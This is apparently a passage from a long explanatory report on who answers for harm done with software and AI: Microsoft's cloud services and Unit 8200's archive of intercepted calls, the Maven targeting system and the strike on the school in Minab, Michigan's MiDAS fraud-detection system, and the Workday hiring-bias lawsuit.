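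In January 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported on leaked documents about Microsoft's work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the ministry paid roughly $10 million for about 19,000 hours of engineering support and consulting, equivalent to about a dozen engineers working full time. In March 2024 the military used 64 times as much of Azure's AI services as in September 2023, the month before the Gaza war began.

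These figures measure how much the military bought, not how it used what it bought. A request to translate an intercepted call and a request to translate a training manual both count as use of AI. But the increase was large enough that employees and members of the public asked what the military was using the technology for.

On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review, supplemented by an outside firm's fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

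On 6 August the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli equivalent of the American NSA, was using Azure to store and analyse the content of millions of Palestinian phone calls every day. The earlier warning about the limits of the review was fair, but these recordings were in Microsoft's own data centres in Europe. According to PC Gamer's summary of the report, the military had used the material to blackmail and jail people in the West Bank and to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

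The report also claimed that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit to build the infrastructure. In May, Microsoft had said that it never created or provided surveillance software for the ministry. Both statements could be true, because an engineer can help a customer store and secure an enormous collection of audio files without writing any program that analyzes them, and perhaps without asking what they contain. Widder and Nafus found a similar attitude among AI engineers who supplied one component of a larger product.

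### How Microsoft confirmed the report

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, saying its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

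The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. They used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft therefore confirmed that the ministry had stored data in the Netherlands but did not establish for itself what the data was, as The Decoder also points out.

There are good reasons for the rule. A hospital would not keep patients' records on a cloud if the owner might look through them whenever a newspaper made an accusation, and the Pentagon insisted on similar privacy when it used Claude. But the rule does not fully explain why the May review found nothing. Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records in May as in September. By September it also had a precise allegation, so investigators knew which customer and data centre to look at.

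Business records could have prompted questions earlier. If a signals intelligence agency's storage bill in a foreign data centre triples within a year while the agency buys large amounts of speech transcription and Arabic translation, the supplier can see without opening a file that it might be storing an archive of intercepted calls. The supplier could ask for a written explanation and refuse to renew the service without one. The agency might lie or say that the answer is secret, but the supplier would at least have to decide whether to continue without knowing.

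### The employees who might have known

Some of Microsoft's staff probably knew more than its headquarters did. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior figures at the company worried that employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Sources familiar with the inquiry said it had examined conflicts between employees' obligations to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Microsoft has said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know the unit was storing intercepted calls on Azure.

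An engineer who works closely with a customer can therefore know exactly what it is doing and still be a poor source of information for the vendor. She may agree with the customer's aims. She may also hold a clearance from the customer's government that forbids her to tell her own managers. OpenAI's engineers could face the same difficulty at the Pentagon, but here the managers are also in another country.

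Microsoft announced in May 2026 that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Local media linked the departure to violations of the company's code of ethics and reported that other managers had also left. Microsoft's final account of the inquiry, published on 4 June, mentions none of these managers. The EFF, an American digital rights group, had already objected that the public should not have to infer a connection between the departure and the inquiry. In a joint letter on 7 May, the EFF, Amnesty International and other organisations had asked Microsoft to release its findings.

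### After the services stopped

Microsoft could switch off a military customer, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. The effect was limited because Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, and the Israeli military had hundreds of others. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that the company would not answer when a reporter asked how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of those. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the five-page account published in June 2026, refers to public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A withdrawal of this kind ends the vendor's involvement, and the customer loses some time and money but may keep the recordings.

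The company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. In August 2026, campaigners who had set up a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters a year earlier told KIRO 7 that the company should end all its work for the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

Microsoft promised changes to how it handles such customers. It is strengthening its review of national security work before signing contracts, and will re-examine how it manages employees' foreign security clearances. Staff can now use a dedicated channel to report concerns about the use of its technology, including anonymously. The channel would help an engineer who is troubled by a project and free to talk about it, but it would help less if the engineer is bound by secrecy, and not at all if the engineer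 sees no problem.

Microsoft will also periodically review how its policies apply to sensitive work, taking account of new information such as a change in a project's scope. Such a review could have uncovered the Israeli archive if someone had treated the ministry's rising use of storage and AI as new information. Microsoft has not said whether a customer's billing records can trigger a review, or whether it will again rely on newspaper reporting to know where to look.

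## The Maven targeting system and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that then included Anthropic's Claude, to help strike many of their targets that day. Critics quickly suspected that AI had picked the school. Later reporting traced the error mainly to an old database entry that nobody had corrected. Maven's role is still uncertain because the Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry.

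### From data to a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. The estimate extends a growth rate that Palantir supplied.

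Analysts used to gather information from many separate systems, and sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said they spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Maven shows the data on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

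For a target that Maven detects itself, such as a vehicle, the process in the Pentagon's demonstrations goes roughly like this:

1. Detection models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. A user selects the target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by factors such as time, distance and fuel.
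4. The user chooses one and orders the strike, once a commander has approved it.
5. Cameras and other sensors show the result in the same software.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

Claude did a different job from the detection models. Palantir supplied it through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users question a language model in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is fifty times faster, and the people who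 check targets would have to speed up by a similar factor to keep up.

A fixed site such as a naval base normally goes through a slower process. The military identifies it years before any war and keeps it on a list, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies a record of what the site is. Central Command's targeting officers use that record to prepare the target, military lawyers review it, and a commander approves the strike. One or two days before the strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

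### Who builds and configures Maven

Palantir writes the platform and, as integrator, connects data and models to it. Anthropic trained Claude. From 2022 the NGA produced the detection models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for Maven's licences and managed its text-based functions. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered the CDAO to assume oversight of the whole system.

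Users can configure Maven too. Palantir provides one tool for creating AI assistants and another for building functions around a language model without writing code. A targeting officer, though formally a user, could in principle do an integrator's work by setting up an assistant that summarises site files, choosing which documents it reads, and sharing it with colleagues.

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, went furthest in using its own staff to configure Maven. When the war began, it moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations centre. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Operations staff brought them problems, and the engineers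 and data scientists had 24 hours to produce a first working version. One tool picked out State Department cables that could affect the command's work, such as those about permission to fly over a country. Another summarised the previous day's flights and cargo in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours.

Palantir's forward-deployed engineers do the same kind of work and know the software better, but Transportation Command's specialists know the cargo business, answer to the same commander as the people using their tools, and are more likely to still be there when a tool fails six months later. The specialists still depend on Palantir because every app runs inside Maven, and Samuelson said that little else on the market could do the same.

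Having in-house engineers does not solve the problem of testing. The team produced more than two apps a day, which cannot have left much time to look for errors. A bad cargo summary might delay a shipment, but Samuelson said other combatant commands could also use the tools, and their staff may not know how little testing an app has had.

It is much harder to say who did this work for the strikes on Iran. CSIS names Palantir as the integrator but does not describe what the company's engineers do inside targeting units. They may have helped Central Command choose and connect its data, or Central Command's own staff may have done all of it.

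### A school listed as a naval base

The school in Minab, Shajareh Tayyebeh, occupied a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that these changes were visible in ordinary satellite images. The school also had a colourful website, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

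An American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database of potential targets. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. The DIA is years late in replacing it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. These details come from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

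A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The official said one analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but the people who developed targets did not know about it. Central Command officers reportedly worked out the coordinates from the DIA's old record without checking it against recent images.

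The New York Times reported that the military's imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from around 2019, at least three years after the building became a school. Even the outdated images may therefore have shown the sports field, and a reviewer who looked closely might have questioned the label.

On the morning of the strike, the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. At about 11:20, at least two missiles hit the building. Just Security counts three missiles and asks whether anyone in the American chain of command reassessed the target between strikes. Anyone there may have had no time to do so, because a surviving teacher said the second missile arrived less than a minute after the first.

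A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A guidance fault or a stray missile is therefore unlikely to explain the strike.

Most counts of the dead are between 156 and 168. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils, which replaced an earlier official figure of 168. Some early reports gave higher figures. In March, *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) gave a count of at least 175.

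### The unpublished inquiry

By 11 March, military investigators had reached a preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to a New York Times report described in Human Rights Watch's *Iran*. The reported cause was outdated targeting data. Central Command then commissioned a formal investigation. By early July, it had finished much of the work and was reviewing the findings.

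The Pentagon has still not published a final report. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain and accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

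President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and that "I don't think it was us." Experts found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to have fired in this war. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that its forces had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply, according to Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

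### How blame moved from Claude to the database

Claude was an obvious suspect. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic the day before the strike, and journalists had recently reported that the military used Claude in capturing Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Early articles also raised the possibility of an AI error in choosing targets, among them Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

The Decoder states as fact the widely repeated claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But CSIS gives the same number for the targets that the military struck with help from Maven as a whole, most of which presumably came from existing lists. Albergotti describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents.

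On 18 March Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him concerned how the military usually handles such sites. He could not establish whether reviewers had asked for a computer comparison of the images. His account fits the later reporting about the database, but his evidence is not enough to rule out any contribution from Maven. Bo, citing the New York Times, wrote more cautiously that the strike had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-based tools.

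AI has since come up again as a possible cause. In November O'Connor summarised media reports as blaming outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

An early account of the strike persists in a public register, the AI Incident Database. Its *Incident 1492* lists Palantir and Anthropic as the alleged developers and the US military as the deployer. An automatic classifier has entered "AI" as the main cause. The entry is based on two news articles, one with a headline that begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Anyone using the database's entries to count how often AI causes deaths would include this one.

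### Testing each possible cause

Six explanations have some support, and a different set of people had control over each:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The DIA's label was about ten years out of date, and the 2019 note never reached the target database | No published account disputes it | The DIA |
| Data settings | Planners can reportedly choose Maven's data and have old records flagged | Nobody has shown how Central Command set these options | Central Command, using options that Palantir built |
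| Claude's output | Claude summarised documents in Maven during the campaign | Officials call an AI fault unlikely, and the old label explains the error without one | Anthropic trained it, Palantir integrated it and military users wrote the requests |
| Interface | Users can pick a target, choose a weapon and order a strike in one program | No outsider knows what the reviewers saw | Palantir, to the Pentagon's requirements |
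| Human review | Several reviews missed visible changes | The label gave reviewers little reason to doubt the target | Central Command's officers, lawyers and commander |
| Tempo | The military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | The wrong label had survived years of peacetime reviews | Political and military leaders |

One way to compare these is to ask whether the strike would probably have happened without each of them. Military experts told Albergotti that a correct label would have taken the school off the target list. The label would have been just as wrong without Claude, and even a perfect summary of the site's file would have described a naval facility.

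Claude could still have failed by not catching the error. Albergotti argues that AI was unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a team of analysts, and a simple internet search would have found the school. That is true only if somebody connects the AI to current information and asks it to look. If an officer had set up an assistant to compare every site on the list with recent images and public maps, and to report any that might be a school, it might well have caught the error. No such check prevented the strike, and if none had been set up, that was a failure of configuration rather than of the model.

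Bo makes the strongest case for blaming data settings. She writes that Maven-type platforms let planners select datasets, flag old records and request further verification. She argues that if Central Command had fed Maven the outdated record with those functions switched off, that would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Her argument depends on the record having passed through Maven, which nobody has publicly established. The settings might also have been less useful than she expects. A warning that a record is old helps only if the system records when somebody last verified it, and the entry might have seemed current if a reviewer had recently glanced at it without changing it.

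The failure of human review is better documented, and it is less surprising than the number of reviewers suggests. If four people work independently and each catches nine errors in ten, only one error in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if all four start from the same DIA label and trust it, they are hardly better than one person, and one error in ten may get through. The lawyers were in this position, because a lawyer can check whether a naval base is a lawful target without finding out whether the building is a naval base.

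Target vetting, a separate review of the intelligence behind a target, was the check most likely to have exposed the old label. It is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has confirmed that Central Command did the vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

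Hegseth had also shrunk another possible safeguard, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction, and it stopped updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military must not strike. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that top commanders had advised him to keep the wider programme and that the department is now considering restoring part of it. The office might have added the school to the list if Hegseth had not shrunk it, but it might also have missed the school, as others did for a decade.

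Nobody was in a hurry from 2016 to 2025, so time pressure cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong in those years. It matters more for the final review. Officials reportedly added hundreds of possible targets in the weeks before the attack. If 20 people working 12 hours a day had two days to recheck 1,000 targets, they would have had about half an hour for each. Central Command surely had more reviewers than that, and half an hour is long enough to look at a recent image. But a reviewer under pressure will probably spend the time on targets that already look doubtful, and nothing about this target's entry looked doubtful.

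Faster targeting also means that errors already in a target list lead to more strikes on wrong sites. CSIS estimates that Maven allowed the military to strike about ten times as many targets in a day as it could before, and by the end of the first month it had struck 13,000 targets. If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong, going from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 raises the number of wrong sites hit each day from one to ten.

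The best-supported explanation is therefore that stale data caused the error, human review failed to catch it, and the pace of operations weakened the final check. Most of the evidence about the interface, the data settings and Claude shows only that they could have contributed.

### What only the Pentagon can check

The records that would settle the remaining questions are in classified systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers opened the school's file in Maven, whether the screen showed the age of the DIA's record, or whether anyone asked Claude about the site. They also cannot tell whether Maven drew data from the analyst's 2019 tool. If it did, the people preparing the strike may have been able to open the note in a few clicks, and the interface and settings would be much more to blame.

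Anthropic can't answer these questions either, because it had no access to Claude's records on classified networks. Palantir may know more, depending on what its engineers could see, but it would need the Pentagon's permission to publish anything classified.

Central Command prepared the target, approved the strike, commissioned the investigation and is reviewing its findings. It may still produce an honest report, and nobody else has the access to investigate as well. But the report could easily concentrate on the fault in the DIA's database, which is already public, and cover little of the command's own use of Maven, without outsiders being able to tell what was missing.

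### Who answers for "decision support"

Militaries often describe software like Maven as decision support, meaning that it informs a person's decision. Palantir lets its customers decide how much of the process a person handles. Polly Scully, the company's UK defence lead, said in May that its system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military" within legal bounds (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, for example, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet.

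The public record supports Palantir's position on Minab fairly well. The government kept the faulty database, prepared the target and approved the strike, and nobody has shown that Palantir's software malfunctioned. However, Scully was talking about how far to automate, which leaves out much of what Palantir controls. The company designs how Maven displays a record, including how easily a user can see that it is ten years old. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians and so do not get them. The Pentagon should have asked for such features, but Palantir, which has worked on military targeting for years, could also have offered them.

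American officials stress that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Nothing published suggests that Maven or Claude fired at the school without a person's approval. But that approval did little to protect the school, because whoever gave it thought the target was a naval facility.

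If people decide, a person or a command should answer for the decision, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. According to Just Security, a war crimes prosecution would be difficult because it would probably have to prove intent. Just Security suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under military law, which requires only that somebody knew or should have known of a duty and failed to perform it. That charge applies only to uniformed service members, so prosecutors could bring it against the officer who took the coordinates from an old record, but not against a civilian at the DIA or an engineer at Palantir. The officer could then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

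Critics argue that a system shares responsibility when it sets the pace and the options. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said reviewers get very little time, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage because the software combines so much of the intelligence.

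The record supports Feldstein's claim about pace, since the military could not have struck 1,000 targets in a day without something like Maven. It doesn't support the idea that Maven offered the school as an option, because the wrong label was older than Maven. Just Security suggests that Maven may have passed the DIA's label along and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer may well trust a label more when it appears on a map alongside 179 other sources, even if none of them has confirmed it.

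Lewis worries more about whether anybody checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides. The Pentagon's inquiry is such a check, but only people with access to it can learn from it. NATO allies also use Maven and have old target lists of their own.

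## Courts and suppliers: Michigan's benefit fraud system and Workday's hiring software

American courts can usually make a benefits agency or a software company hand over its records, whereas the Pentagon can keep its records of the Minab strike secret. In Michigan, people whom a computer system had accused of benefit fraud sued both the state and the contractors that helped build the system. In California, job applicants are suing Workday, a maker of application-screening software, but not the employers that rejected them.

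### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, known as MiDAS, on 1 October 2013. It looked for signs of fraud, decided many cases without a person and then collected the money. Judge David Lawson, who heard the claimants' federal lawsuit, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed if-then rules called logic trees, which he describes in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. A typical case went like this:

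1. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter.
2. The agency asked the employer to break the wages down by week. If the employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, a method called income spreading.
3. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.
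4. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS found that she had intentionally committed fraud.
5. It demanded repayment, a penalty and interest. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

Income spreading made honest people look dishonest. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would record wages of $600 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have hidden $600 in every week that she truthfully reported earning nothing.

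Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, believes this happened to her. The agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in 2014 and calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in total. It then added a penalty of four times that amount.

Answering the questionnaire did not always protect a claimant from a fraud finding. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and then why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The possible reasons included "I needed the money" and two stating that somebody else had filed or certified the claim. If she chose any of these three, MiDAS found intentional fraud, even if she had answered "no" to the first question.

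Many claimants say they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS could examine claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped checking their benefit accounts. Those who had chosen email got a message that told them to check their account but didn't mention fraud. The agency also kept sending letters to addresses after the post office had returned earlier ones.

### What the reviews found

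The agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the ones it had made. Of the first 22,427 cases it checked, it overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). It then reviewed about 28,000 cases that MiDAS had identified but in which staff had some part. About halfway through, it had overturned 47.5% of those (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). It had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the reversed cases. In the end, it reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

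Some of the 93% may have reported something incorrectly, because examiners in the later review overturned every finding that relied on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever the claimant had done. Kristen Mendyk, another of those who sued, admitted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. Fraud under Michigan law requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess, so it had no proper basis for these findings even where somebody had been overpaid.

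The lower error rate in cases where staff were involved suggests that people caught some mistakes, though those cases may have differed in other ways. Staff could not have caught them all, because they had to apply the same logic trees. An examiner who saw that a claimant had not replied would find fraud, just as the software would.

### Who designed the system

Two contractors did much of the work. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency on fraud and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt a product it already sold. The same court's early *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* also lists a third contractor, the analytics company SAS Institute, as a defendant, but SAS was out of the case by December 2020.

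In a ruling that month, the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, Lawson described what each party had contributed:

| Party | What it did |
|---|---|
| The agency | Wrote the logic trees, approved the forms and had the final say over everything |
| CSG | Recommended income spreading, helped write the specification, and managed the schedule and budget |
| FAST | Coded the logic trees, configured "almost all aspects" of MiDAS, built templates for letters, trained staff and maintained the system |

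CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It also recommended a clearer questionnaire that mentioned fraud and the amount at stake, but the agency did not adopt it. CSG proposed that examiners review the computer's recommendations and get a manager's approval whenever they disagreed. This would have put a person in the process but made it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree. The specification that CSG helped write went further, requiring software that could decide all types of issue "without staff intervention".

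Some agency staff saw problems. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had directed the agency and later led its policy group, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and nobody had listened. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, got updates on the project every week or two and could approve any change. She testified that she knew of no "issues" with MiDAS, although she had stopped it from deciding fraud cases in August 2015 after staff told her it was finding fraud too often.

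### Suing a contractor as part of the state

Cole, Mendyk and others filed their federal lawsuit, known as *Cahoo*, in March 2017. Their main surviving claim was that the defendants had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company ordinarily cannot violate this right. Section 1983, a federal law, makes an exception for a company so entwined with a government that courts treat it as a "state actor". Working on public contracts does not by itself make a company a state actor, even if it has no other business.

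Lawson decided in 2018 that FAST and CSG could be state actors, and confirmed this in January 2022 in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. FAST's employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and continually sought approval from agency managers, though FAST argued that it had merely supplied software and that state officials did not control the company. CSG's employees did much the same and led teams that included state staff. Clay Tierney, the agency official in charge of the project, was the "dotted line supervisor" of both companies' employees.

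Forward-deployed engineers often work in these conditions. A vendor that puts engineers inside a public agency to improve a system may therefore have to answer for violations of the constitutional rights of people it never deals with. But this was one trial judge's conclusion about one project, and Lawson himself noted that the courts have no clear formula.

### Whether the contractors caused the harm

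The claimants also had to show, for each company, that the harm would not have occurred without its work and that it could have foreseen the harm. FAST and CSG replied that the agency had made every important decision.

Lawson rejected that reply for CSG in March 2021, in the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Three months earlier, he had written that merely advising somebody who then harms others is not enough for liability, but that CSG had gone further by managing the project. In March he added that an agency that hires experts because it lacks expertise will naturally follow their recommendations. He compared CSG to a probation department that had recommended a religious alcohol programme. A court had held the department responsible for violating the probationer's religious freedom, although a judge had made the final decision.

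He found FAST's argument "more compelling" because FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies. The agency had also been treating silence as fraud before it hired FAST. But FAST had promised software that would comply with state and federal law, and it kept MiDAS running after the launch. Tierney testified that FAST's staff had helped write the questionnaires, but two other agency officials testified that no contractor had been involved.

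FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, at a time when no law prohibited automated decisions. Lawson pointed out that Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative. (A separate doctrine, the government contractor defence, protects some suppliers that build what a government specifies.)

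These rulings allowed the claims to continue towards a trial. No jury ever decided whether FAST or CSG was liable.

### Who paid

Lawson had meanwhile refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of all 67,740 people MiDAS had affected. Some had never received a notice, others had ignored theirs, and income spreading had affected only some of them. He thought these differences would require separate evidence about each person. His refusal greatly limited the contractors' potential liability, because only a handful of named individuals were still suing them.

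In June 2023 a federal appeals court ended the case against Geskey and Moffet-Massey because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Officials are immune from damages without such a showing. The companies did not have this immunity, so those that took the agency's instructions were still in the case after the director with the power to stop MiDAS had left it. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that FAST and CSG settled in January 2024.

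The payments on public record came from the state. In 2017 the agency agreed to refund $20.8 million, partly from the trust fund that pays unemployment benefits and partly from its penalty and interest fund, according to the business association SBAM. The penalty fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, an increase SBAM connects to MiDAS. Some refunds may therefore have come from money the agency had taken from other people.

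The state also paid damages in a separate lawsuit. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time when the agency demanded $19,910 from him, but it seized his tax refund anyway. It later declared its own findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for such violations of Michigan's constitution. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test and thought it ruled out damages in this case.

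The state settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. An earlier ruling on deadlines had excluded most victims. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, but only 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 of those filed claims (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). Legal fees and other costs left $13.2 million, an average of about $4,100 per claimant.

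### How employers use Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, many of them to receive and manage job applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements. Fetch finds people who applied for earlier jobs and shows them to recruiters. Each employer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it.

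Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

Mobley's case against Workday is before Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon. American discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents. Workday argued that it was only a software supplier, but in July 2024 Lin ruled that Mobley could sue it as the employers' agent.

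Lin's reasoning depended on what the employers had delegated. An employer that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet is still doing its own screening, so the company that made the spreadsheet software is not its agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which is traditionally a job for an employer's staff. Lin saw no reason to treat delegating this job to software differently from delegating it to a person at an outside firm. Otherwise, employers could weaken the discrimination laws by automating their hiring.

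She rejected a claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley could still argue that the tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true because nobody had yet produced evidence. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes the case as a court holding a company liable for its AI agent. But no court has found Workday liable, and under Lin's ruling Workday itself, rather than its software, could be the agent.

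### The case in late 2026

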